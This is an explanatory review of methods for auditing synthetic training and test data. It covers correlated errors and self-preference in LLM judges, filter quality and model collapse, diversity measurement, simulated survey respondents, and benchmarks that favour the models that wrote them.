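Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response in 91–93% of pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the errors of the two judges in the table had a correlation of 0.56, both among right items and among wrong ones, 4.1% of the kept items would be wrong instead of 1.9%.

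Adding independent judges helps little if they are often wrong. Hossain and colleagues added weaker models, whose errors had little correlation with those of the leading models, but a vote of six leading and five weaker models was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more varied errors. Three leading models checked whether agents' work met written requirements, and their errors overlapped on average by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions as compulsory. But a 16% overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the judges err independently. If two judges each erred at random on 10% of items, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the items that either got wrong.

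Sometimes the models are right and the label is wrong, as with the faulty answer keys in GSM-Plus. *MMLU-Pro*, a multiple-choice benchmark, contains 160 questions that all 37 models in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) got wrong. On a few of them, all or nearly all the models chose the same "wrong" answer because of a flaw in the test. A builder should therefore read such questions before deleting them.

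### Self-preference in judges

A judge that comes from the same model as the generator may favour that model's answers, which researchers call self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did, and all eight favoured their own answers. Telling the models who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so it doesn't depend on seeing a name.

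This method compares rankings of the same answer, so its results aren't distorted when some models write better answers than others. Ordinary mistakes can still affect the results, because a model that got something wrong when answering is likely to get it wrong again when judging.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They took cases in which a judge had to choose between its own wrong or inferior answer and a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with a similarly poor one from another model. Judges often chose that answer too. On average, this effect accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods, which suggests that most of the apparent bias comes from judges being unsure on questions they can't answer. Some bias remained, however. Google's Gemma 2 9B favoured its own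 inferior answers 43.5% of the time on one benchmark, and about 23 percentage points of that was specific to its own answers.

Most of the models in that test were older, but stronger ones may not be safer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models give fewer wrong answers but are more biased towards the wrong answers they do give. It also found that having the judge reason at length reduced the bias, but Roytburg and colleagues saw little evidence that this helps.

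The explanation hardly matters for the quality of the data, because the wrong item gets through either way, but it does affect the remedy. Using a judge from another model family removes self-preference and reduces preference leakage, in which a judge favours models related to it. It doesn't help when the question is too hard for both the generator and the judge.

### How good a filter must be to prevent collapse

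Filtering can also help prevent model collapse, and Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the filter has to be. In their simplest case, each item has one of two labels, and the generator gets a share p of the labels wrong. The filter keeps a right label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Right labels are then a majority of what remains if pψ is less than (1 − p)φ, which means that p must be below

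1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues call this the breakdown point. They proved that, with unlimited data, a student model learns the correct rule if p is below this point and the exact opposite if p is above it. The breakdown point is 0.5 without a filter. It rises to 0.75 with the judge that catches 70% of wrong items (φ = 0.9, ψ = 0.3), and to about 0.56 with the judge that catches 30%.

By this standard, a generator with a 15% error rate needs no filter. That conclusion depends on unlimited data and on errors being random rather than concentrated in one kind of item.

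The theory did fairly well in an experiment with less ideal conditions. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that close in 60.4% of cases. But the model often failed to pick out a good candidate, and the one it rated most likely was that close only 19.2% of the time.

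A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original generator. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to a filter that keeps every right answer and just over half of the wrong ones.

A model that wrote better data was not always better at filtering it. In a second experiment, a Llama 2 model wrote news summaries, and different models selected which ones to train on. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Llama 2's own selections worked better, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. Yunzhen Feng told Communications of the ACM that self-assessment works better in some cases than in others, and that adding other models, human assessments or written rules improves it.

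*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later proved for linear regression that repeated filtering and retraining pull a model towards whatever the filter treats as correct. Suppose the true value is 0, the filter treats 1 as correct, and the model starts at −2. If each round halves the distance to 1, the model moves to −0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625, and gradually approaches 1. Its error falls for two rounds and then rises, so a builder who saw only the first two rounds would conclude that the method worked.

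Yi and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a filter rated most realistic. The images improved greatly in the early rounds, and the generator's score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. However, the filter was trained on those 60,000 images, so much of the improvement came indirectly from real data. With filters trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

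A stricter filter isn't always better, even if it never makes a mistake. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a filter that accepts an answer only if it is within a set distance of the truth. When training updated only some of the student model's parameters, tightening the limit first reduced the student's error and then increased it. A tighter limit leaves fewer items, and it can leave a larger share of items on which the generator was already accurate, from which the student can learn less.

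### Auditing what the filter kept and rejected

An audit of only the kept items measures the remaining error rate, but that rate could be low because the generator is good, even if the filter is useless. Judging the filter also requires auditing a sample of the rejected items.

The judge that catches 70% of wrong items keeps 810 of the 1,000 and rejects 190. Suppose readers check 200 of the kept items and find 11 wrong, then check 100 of the rejected items and find 55 wrong. At those rates, the filter kept about 45 wrong items and rejected about 105, so it caught 70% of the wrong items. The other 45 rejected items that readers checked were right, so the filter threw away about 85 good items in total. Readers should see the two samples mixed together, with the judge's verdicts hidden.

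The results should also be broken down by kind of item, since a filter can work well overall and fail on one subject. *CasualSynth* (2026) compared its filter with human judgements of 500 samples and measured how many accepted items contained factual errors. It recommends brief human audits to find subjects on which the filter is less than 90% accurate, and stricter rules for those subjects.

Anyone filtering with model judges also has to decide how to handle missing verdicts. In the study of programming feedback, 9.7% of verdicts were unusable, mostly because the judges had not followed the required format. When Jain and colleagues used the majority vote to estimate the share of each model's feedback that was valid, the largest error was 14.8 percentage points. It fell to 4.8 after they repaired most of the missing verdicts. Rejecting items with four votes against them reduced it to 2.8,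 but they chose that threshold using the same human labels, so a fair test would need new ones.

A judge's measured acceptance rates can also be used to correct such an estimate. If a judge accepts 81% of all items, and is known to accept 90% of right ones and 30% of wrong ones, the share of right items is (0.81 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 85%. This works poorly with a lenient judge. If the judge accepts 96% of right items and 75% of wrong ones, an error of one point in the overall share it accepts changes the estimate by almost five points.

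Jain and colleagues used human labels for five models' feedback to fit a more elaborate version of this correction, and reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. Their method assumes that a judge's rates are the same for every generator. Self-preference is a reason to doubt this assumption, so a builder who switches generators should audit the filter again.

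## Checking the collection as a whole for missing variety and skew

Audits and filters check items one at a time, so a dataset can pass both and still be bad. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 responses, 604 compared time to a river. An auditor would pass every one of these, since a river metaphor is fine on its own, but a student model trained on this set would learn to produce little else.

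Missing variety can also hurt a model when every item has a correct answer. For X-Coder, Wu and colleagues trained the same model separately on two sets of about 200,000 generated solutions. The model solved 60.3% of the problems in a coding benchmark after training on 200,000 programming problems with one solution each, but only 52.5% after training on 25,000 problems with eight solutions each.

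### Near-copies and repeated wording

Reading samples is a poor way to find copies. If every item in a file of 10,000 has exactly one near-copy, half the file is redundant, yet a random sample of 100 items has only about a 39% chance of containing at least one matching pair. A program that compares every item with every other finds all 5,000 pairs.

Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, had open models generate substitutes for three human-made datasets, which cover four language tasks. They used MinHash with a strict cut-off of 0.4 to find pairs of generated items that were too similar, and kept a subset that contained no such pairs. They also removed items that closely copied the human originals. To match the size of the human datasets, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much data, partly because some tasks needed cautious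 settings that made the output more repetitive. A builder should record how many copies a filter removes, because a rising number means the generator is running out of new items to produce.

Items can pass a duplicate filter and still begin the same way. A few lines of code can count how often each five-word opening appears and list the most common phrases. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked many models to describe a range of phone cases, and both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

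Zhang and colleagues list standard measures of variety, such as the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio falls as a file gets longer, because common words keep recurring, so it can be compared fairly only between files of the same size.

### Grouping items by embedding

"I've forgotten my password" and "How do I get back into my account?" can be the same request, but they share almost no words, so a check of wording treats them as different. To compare meaning, the builder can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two embeddings are, is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. A clustering program can then group the items, and the builder reads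 a few from each group and looks at the group sizes.

The groups are useful for choosing which examples to read, but less reliable as a measure of diversity. Wu and colleagues embedded 10,000 X-Coder problems, used t-SNE to reduce the embeddings to two dimensions, and split them into ten clusters. The cluster centres were on average 0.613 apart, compared with 0.507 for another generated code dataset, which the researchers took as a sign of greater diversity. This is weak evidence, because the clustering would have produced ten groups from any dataset, and t-SNE does not preserve the distances between separate groups.

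Plotting data in two dimensions can also hide variety. Jiang and colleagues plotted time metaphors from 25 models this way and saw two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer models and 12 topics, two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the variation. They found between 4 and 52 clusters, depending on the topic and the clustering method.

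They learned more by having a language model label what each response compared time to. River appeared in 80.5% of responses, sculptor in 18.4% and weaver in 13.6% (some responses used several metaphors). The labels showed one dominant idea and a long list of rare ones, which neither the plot nor the cluster counts had made clear.

### Measuring coverage

Once every item has a category, one number can describe how evenly the items are spread. The effective number of categories is

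exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of items in category i. If the items are spread evenly over five categories, the effective number is 5. If 80 of 100 customer requests are about passwords, 10 about refunds and 10 about deliveries, it is only 1.9. But a set split evenly between passwords and refunds scores 2.0, almost the same, so the builder should also look at the share of the largest category.

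The measured variety depends on what counts as one item. Schaeffer and colleagues got an effective number of 6.2 for the time metaphors when they counted every comparison in every response. But 132 responses offered several metaphors, and most of the rare ideas appeared only in those. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, and 85% compared time to a river.

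No such measure can show that a category is missing. To find missing categories, the builder has to compare the data with a plan. If the prompts for a recipe app crossed four diets with five cuisines and three levels of difficulty, a table of counts will show which of the 60 combinations have no items. The count has to use the finished items rather than the prompts, because generators don't always follow the plan. When Wu and colleagues asked a model to choose programming concepts and write a problem around them in a single step, it often chose fewer concepts and wrote a problem that was too simple. The builder should also count again after filtering, which can change the mix. In the Excel project, filtering with a judge more than halved the share of one type of error.

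Some of the most useful categories to check are ones nobody planned. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on real competition problems with official difficulty ratings, then applied it to 1,000 of their generated problems. It rated 90.4% of them at 2400 or 2600, while only about 18% of the real problems fall in that range. Nearly half the real problems are rated below 2000, compared with 1.6% of the generated ones. The effective number of rating levels, out of 12, is more than 10 for the real problems but only 2.8 for the generated ones.

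A person reading these problems one by one would find each suitably hard. The skew toward hard problems was partly deliberate, though the researchers think it probably explains why their student model improved less on easy ones. They also call the classifier "only a coarse estimator", since it was right 84% of the time on real problems. It may be less accurate on generated problems, particularly if it treats an elaborate story as a sign of difficulty.

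For text about people, the counts should cover both how often groups such as men and women, regions and age bands appear and what the text says about each group, because a model trained on the data can inherit bias even when the numbers look balanced. For opinions, the builder needs a list of viewpoints, usually best drawn from what real people have said.

### The user-simulator experiment

Wu and Khatua, two Stanford researchers, spent a month trying to train a user simulator on generated data. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, they describe a Reddit post that asked whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives. With a basic prompt, a model gave the balanced answer that social media is fine if you use it consciously and harmful if you don't. With a more careful prompt, the model took a side but gave much the same reasons each time.

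Many of the real replies made fun of the person asking. Others were emotional, or tried to explain why Reddit had become so political. One person disagreed, saying that being able to ignore politics is a privilege. Someone who counted only "agree" and "disagree" could have concluded that the generated replies covered both sides, and missed that they lacked most of the variety in the real ones.

Wu and Khatua then trained one model on 10,000 generated replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same amount of computing and the same method, GRPO. In GRPO, a model writes several responses to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. They scored the responses with BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare a response with the reference reply. The score rose steadily on the generated replies but barely moved on the real ones. A developer who had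 tested the method only on generated data would have thought it worked.

To find out why, they measured how predictable each kind of reply was to Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had not been trained on either dataset. For each reply, they averaged the logarithm of the probability that Qwen gave to each token. Replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell in the same narrow, high-probability range as Qwen's own, even though the two models come from different companies. The human replies covered a much wider range of lower probabilities.

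Wu and Khatua conclude that training on generated replies keeps a model within a region that all language models already share. That fits the measurements, but the flat score on real data could have another cause. If one person mocks a post and the next sympathises, no single response can resemble both replies, so BERTScore may be a poor target for real conversation whatever data the model learns from. Wu and Khatua also infer that gains on generated data would probably not carry over to real users. This is plausible, but the training curves alone don't prove it. They acknowledge that a more varied set of prompts, or a small amount of real data used as seeds, might have done better.

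Real data for comparison is also becoming harder to find. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three of their prompts from paid volunteers online, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models. A builder who wants a human baseline is safer with text that predates ChatGPT.

### How a model learns from each item

Lago and colleagues compared generated and human data by watching what happens to each item during training. They trained a small model and recorded, at each step, the probability it gave to the item's correct label. This produces three measures:

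- **Confidence** is the average of those probabilities.
- **Variability** is their standard deviation.
- **Correctness** is how often the model's top choice was right.

If the probabilities for an item with two possible labels are 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, its confidence is 0.60, its variability is about 0.24 and its correctness is 75%. Items with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn. Items with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and they often include mislabeled ones. Items with high variability are ambiguous.

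The generated examples for judging sentiment and emotion were mostly easier than the human ones. Gemma 27B, the largest generator, produced a realistic mix of easy and hard sentiment examples, but hardly any hard emotion examples. In dependency parsing, which marks how the words in a sentence relate to each other, the generated data instead had no easy items, while the human data had many. This was probably because the generators could not reliably produce valid parses. The researchers had to repair the structure of about 28% of the generated parses.

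None of the four kinds of prompt tested had a consistent effect, including one that showed the generator easy, hard and ambiguous examples and asked for more ambiguous ones. The choice of generator mattered more.

They then trained a larger model on each dataset and tested it on human-written text.

| Task | Score with human data | Scores with generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (five grades) | 58.1 | 38.3–43.0 |
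| Emotions | 59.0 | 26.4–40.8 |
| Parts of speech | 93.0 | 71.9–82.2 |
| Dependency parsing | 93.2 | 8.5–24.9 |

The human training data came from the same sources as the test data, which gave it an advantage. But on restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, a different source, training on the human sentiment data still gave a score of 57.1, compared with 44.1 at best for the generated data. Either missing variety or wrong labels could explain this gap, and the generators in the table were small, with at most 12 billion parameters. In a further test, a model trained on the most confidently learned third of the human data still did well, while the same third of the generated data was generally a poor training set. This suggests that the easy generated items lacked useful variety that the easy human items had.

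### Simulated survey respondents

Checking the whole collection matters most when a model stands in for a population. In silicon sampling, a researcher gives a model a description such as "woman, in her thirties", has it answer a questionnaire, and repeats this for many descriptions. The averages are often good. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 simulated 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples. Its estimates of 476 treatment effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and it did at least as well as human forecasters. This is the strongest result in favour of the method, but a correlation doesn't test whether effects are the right size, since it would be perfect even if every estimate were twice the true effect.

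Averages for smaller groups are less reliable. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a test by G. Elliott Morris and Verasight, a polling firm with a commercial interest in surveys of real people. The models' estimates of approval of Donald Trump and voting intention differed from the real figures by 4 to 23 percentage points. The error for demographic groups averaged about 8 points and reached 15 for Black respondents. About 3% of real people answered "don't know", but even the best model almost never did.

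Simulated answers also tend to vary too little, which *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) calls a consistent finding. One cause can affect any predictive model, not only language models. If 60% of a group supports a policy, a model that makes its best guess for each member separately may predict that everyone supports it. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, also found too little variation in conventional statistical predictions. In that study, language models given some of a Taiwanese voter's survey answers predicted the others with 52% accuracy, within 6 points of a model trained on the same population.

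Simulated respondents can match the real spread of answers on every question and still be unrealistic as individuals. Suppose half of all real respondents say yes to two questions and the other half say no to both. If half the simulated respondents say yes to the first and no to the second, and the other half say the reverse, each question still gets 50% yes, but no simulated respondent gives the same pair of answers as a real one.

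In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measured how well simulated respondents cover the variety of real ones. For each real respondent, they found the simulated one whose answers to 100 questions were most similar. Their score is the distance within which 95% of real respondents had such a match, divided by the corresponding distance between real respondents and their nearest real neighbours. A second sample of real people should score about 1, and higher scores mean that some kinds of people are missing from the simulated sample.

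| Source of simulated respondents | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The second row is a deliberately crude method that ignores any connection between one person's answers, but it did better than all six LLMs. The copula is a standard statistical model that also reproduces how the answers to each pair of questions are related. Both methods had an unfair advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they used for the test. Some changes, such as using a more capable LLM like GPT-5.4 or having the LLM reason for longer, brought individual LLMs close to or ahead of the crude method, but none matched the copula.

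In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 language models answer 68 questions about work as if they were real Lithuanian employees, then scored how well the results reproduced the statistical structure of the real survey. The best model scored 0.81. A copula fitted only to other employees' answers did about as well, at 0.82, and the employees' own answers scored 0.89.

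The models captured some group differences well. Switching a simulated respondent's description between employee and manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. But each simulated person's answers were too uniform, with a typical spread of 0.79 points on the answer scale, compared with 1.19 for real people. A simple classifier could distinguish every model's simulated sample from the human one.

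The missing structure can lead to false findings. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third. None of the seven appeared in the human data, but four were statistically significant in the simulated data. The human survey covered only 263 employees, so it could have missed a small real effect, but that is unlikely to explain all four. A prediction model trained on simulated answers also did worse on real people than guessing the average.

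Defenders of the method regard these problems as solvable. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) lists lack of diversity as one of five "tractable" challenges and suggests remedies such as basing each simulated person on an interview. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, provides some evidence for this. Its simulated people gave more varied answers when the model saw a real person's other survey answers as well as their demographics. They also reproduced interactions between several factors that the versions based only on demographics missed. However, the researchers removed only the question they wanted to predict, so the model could still use answers to closely related questions.

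The same defenders recommend simulations for now only in exploratory work such as pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. Simulations are sensible for testing the wording of a question, but not for deciding how many people to survey. The number needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a researcher whose simulated answers have half the standard deviation of real ones would recruit a quarter of the people required.

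### Whether other models or prompts add variety

A builder who finds too little variety can add a second generator. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much this helps, using 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages and 23 open models. The average cosine similarity between two answers to the same prompt was 0.857 when both came from the same model, 0.750 when they came from different models, and 0.657 when they came from different people. Using different models therefore closed about half of the gap between one model and different people. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

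Davey and colleagues found the same pattern without embeddings, by comparing the sets of four-character sequences in each pair of answers. The overlap was 0.275 between answers from one model and 0.133 between answers from different people, and it hardly changed when they cut every answer to 500 characters. They also found that some of the smallest models looked very diverse in Japanese and Basque because they were writing gibberish. A diversity score can rise because the data has got worse, so it should be read alongside an error rate.

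High similarity scores are also easy to over-interpret. Jiang and colleagues reported that one model's answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with scores of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that 20–32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as that, so the model's answers were still unusually similar, but less so than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

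Asking for variety helps a little. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt on 12 topics, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, or asking it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The responses' embeddings became much more spread out. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of responses with no identifiable idea roughly doubled, from 20% to 39–45%. Much of the added variety may have been in the wording rather than the ideas.

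Specifying the variety in the prompts is probably more dependable. A program can give each request its own subject, viewpoint and level of difficulty, drawn from a list based on real data. The generator then doesn't have to choose them, and the builder can count how often it followed the instructions.

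## Checking generated data that will be used as a test

A faulty test misleads every decision based on its scores, such as which model to buy, which dataset to keep or which version to release, while a faulty training set harms the models trained on it. A faulty test is also harder to catch, because testing a student model will show if it is poor, but people rarely check the test itself.

### Wrong answer keys

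If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%, and only a model that gives some of the same wrong answers can score higher.

The effect of a faulty answer key on rankings depends on whether any of the models share its mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers in the key are wrong. If no model shares those mistakes, every model loses about 5% of its marks, and a two-point gap between two models shrinks to 1.9 points. But when a language model wrote the key, the wrong entries are that model's own mistakes, and related models are likely to repeat them. If model B comes from the same family as the generator and model A does not, B is likely to get credit for some of its wrong answers, which raises its score relative to A's.

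| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers to the 950 questions with a correct key | 880 | 870 |
| True answers to the 50 questions with a wrong key | 40 | 15 |
| Wrong answers that match the wrong key | 5 | 30 |
| True accuracy | 92.0% | 88.5% |
| Score on the test | 88.5% | 90.0% |

Model A is 3.5 points more accurate but scores 1.5 points lower. In the worst case, one model repeats all 50 mistakes in the answer key and the other answers those 50 questions correctly, which shifts the gap between them by 100 marks, or 10 points. In general, if a fraction e of the key is wrong, the gap can shift by up to 2e.

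Wrong answer keys can also lower scores without changing the order. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 750 generated tasks that an agent carries out with online tools. Each task came from a recorded run in which another agent had reached the goal. The researchers scored those recordings by the tasks' own rules and found that 104 tasks were inconsistent with their recordings. Dropping these tasks raised every model's score by about six points and left the ranking unchanged.

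The same project shows the value of not relying on reference answers when grading. Reviewers judged 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct, so a grader that compared answers with the references could have penalised good work on about one task in five. Kamiński and colleagues had ignored the reference answers and checked what each agent did, for instance whether it had called a suitable tool or obtained a required value.

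Questions that nearly every model gets wrong are worth rechecking, because the questions themselves may be faulty. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests model judges on generated pairs of conversations. One conversation in each pair contains a deliberate flaw, and the judge has to identify the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. The researchers read 120 random pairs and found that 17 were mislabelled or ambiguous (14%, 95% interval 9% to 22%). These were mostly among the hardest pairs, so the researchers removed the hardest 5% of all pairs from the published test.

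That rule also removes questions that separate strong models, because those questions tend to be hard. In this case, putting the hardest pairs back barely changed the ranking. Tests written by people have faulty items too. Tang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of the questions in heavily used parts of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, contain errors.

### What people had to fix in DisastQA

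A test question can have a correct answer key and still be bad. *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 2,000 multiple-choice and 1,000 open-ended questions about disaster response. For the multiple-choice part, a language model turned short search queries into full questions, using a relevant passage for each. It then wrote one correct answer and three wrong ones, which typically changed a detail such as a date, a place or the size of an earthquake.

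In a pilot, Chen and colleagues found that the wrong options the model wrote were often too easy to rule out. Experts therefore checked every draft to make sure the passage supported the right answer, and edited the questions for accuracy, clarity and difficulty.

An audit that checks only the answer key can easily miss weak options. Some of the model's wrong options were simple negations, and others had nothing to do with the context. If two of the four options are absurd, someone who knows nothing about floods has a 50% chance of guessing right instead of 25%. One simple check is to give a model the options without the question. If it picks the right one much more than a quarter of the time, something in the wording gives the answer away.

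The experts rewrote the weak options, and two of the experts checked that each question had exactly one right answer. Experts then solved 1,000 of the questions and matched the key on 954. The 46 mismatches could be due to wrong keys, expert mistakes or questions that were still ambiguous. The check would have been stronger with outsiders, because the five researchers who revised the questions also did all the checking.

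Generators also tend to write questions that are too easy. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compared models' accuracy on generated and human-written questions. In one case, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.743. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the questions, every model scored close to 100% and the correlation fell to 0.276.

### Tests that favour their author

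Suppose a generator gives Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, as Alpaca did. If it puts that answer in a test's key and then grades the responses, it will mark the correct answer, Dodoma, wrong. The score then measures agreement with the generator, which would get full marks by repeating its own answers. Khan and Misri acknowledged this limit for Laya, whose accuracy score measures agreement with the Qwen model that labelled its test.

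*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model gains on a test it wrote. Seven models each wrote a maths test and a language-understanding test, then took all the tests. Because some tests were harder than others, the researchers divided each model's score on a test by the average score of all seven models. This ratio was higher on models' own tests than on a human-written benchmark, by an average of 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average score is 60%, those are advantages of about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

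The researchers also tried to separate the causes of the bias. Having a model reword human questions raised its ratio in maths by 0.021, letting it choose the questions, with independent wording and answers, raised it by 0.025, and letting it write the answer key for human questions raised it by 0.092. They attributed 67% of the bias in maths and 80% in language to wrong keys. These percentages are rough, because the three effects add up to more than the total bias and OpenAI's o3-mini supplied the independent wording and answers that should have come from people, but the answer key still had a far larger effect than the other two causes.

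Many tasks have no answer key, so the model that writes a test influences the results through its questions and its grading. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text graded the translations. Each model ranked itself first overall. The models gave themselves average ranks of 1.12 to 1.22, where 1 is best, and gave the other models 1.46 to 1.78.

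To separate the effect of writing the texts from the effect of grading, Xu and colleagues replaced the grader with an independent translation metric. The models still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on their own texts than on their rivals'. When the models also did the grading, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

One likely cause is that the models write these languages badly, each in its own way. Gemini repeated short phrases at least ten times in 22% of its texts, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1 and none for Claude. Each model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Choosing the 50 most varied texts from each set of 200 reduced the bias, and starting from English texts nearly removed it.

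When the models wrote and graded chat questions in English or Korean, the bias was near zero for Gemini and Claude. The researchers report this as a general result, but GPT-4.1 placed itself about 0.21 places too high in both languages, almost the same as its 0.22 in Bemba. Writing a test in English therefore doesn't fully protect against the bias.

Newer models can also rank higher on tests they wrote themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations in RankJudge, and it ranked second of 21 judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order. Tang and colleagues had been surprised that Opus did worse than an older Claude model. They tried four new prompts without success and concluded that Opus had reached the limit of its ability. Changing which model wrote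 the conversations helped Opus much more than any of those prompts did, so at least part of its low rank came from the test.

Other studies have found little or no advantage. In *DynamicMCPBench*, models scored only 0.5 points higher on average on tasks written by their own family. The tasks came from many contributors, the largest of which wrote only 18%. *ProMQA* (2024), a set of questions about step-by-step activities, reports no sign that models scored higher on questions they had generated. People had checked the questions, and the models answered them using images that the generator had not seen.

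Even when an average is near zero, there can be large exceptions. In DynamicMCPBench, GLM-5.1 scored 71.9 on its own family's tasks and 46.4 on the rest, though some of that gap may be because those tasks were easier for every model. Removing each model's own-family tasks lowered GLM-5.1's overall score from 50.3 to 46.4 and moved it from second place to third.

The studies disagree less than they seem to. The bias was strongest where the author's own judgement determined what counted as good, and it mostly disappeared where human checks or the recorded behaviour of real tools determined this instead.

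### Preference leakage

A biased grader can raise a model's score even if that model wrote none of the test. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied student models trained on data from a teacher model that is related to the LLM judge. The student picks up the teacher's style, and the judge gives that style higher scores. LLM judges are known to score their own answers higher, but here the answers come from a different model.

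The study covers three relationships between teacher and judge: they are the same model, one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or they belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, so these were unlikely to have already picked up another model's style. The three models that wrote the answers then acted as judges, comparing pairs of the fine-tuned models on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

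The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons, and Gemini prefers that student in only 40%. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth more than that, so the score is 20%. (The full formula averages this figure over both students.)

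| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

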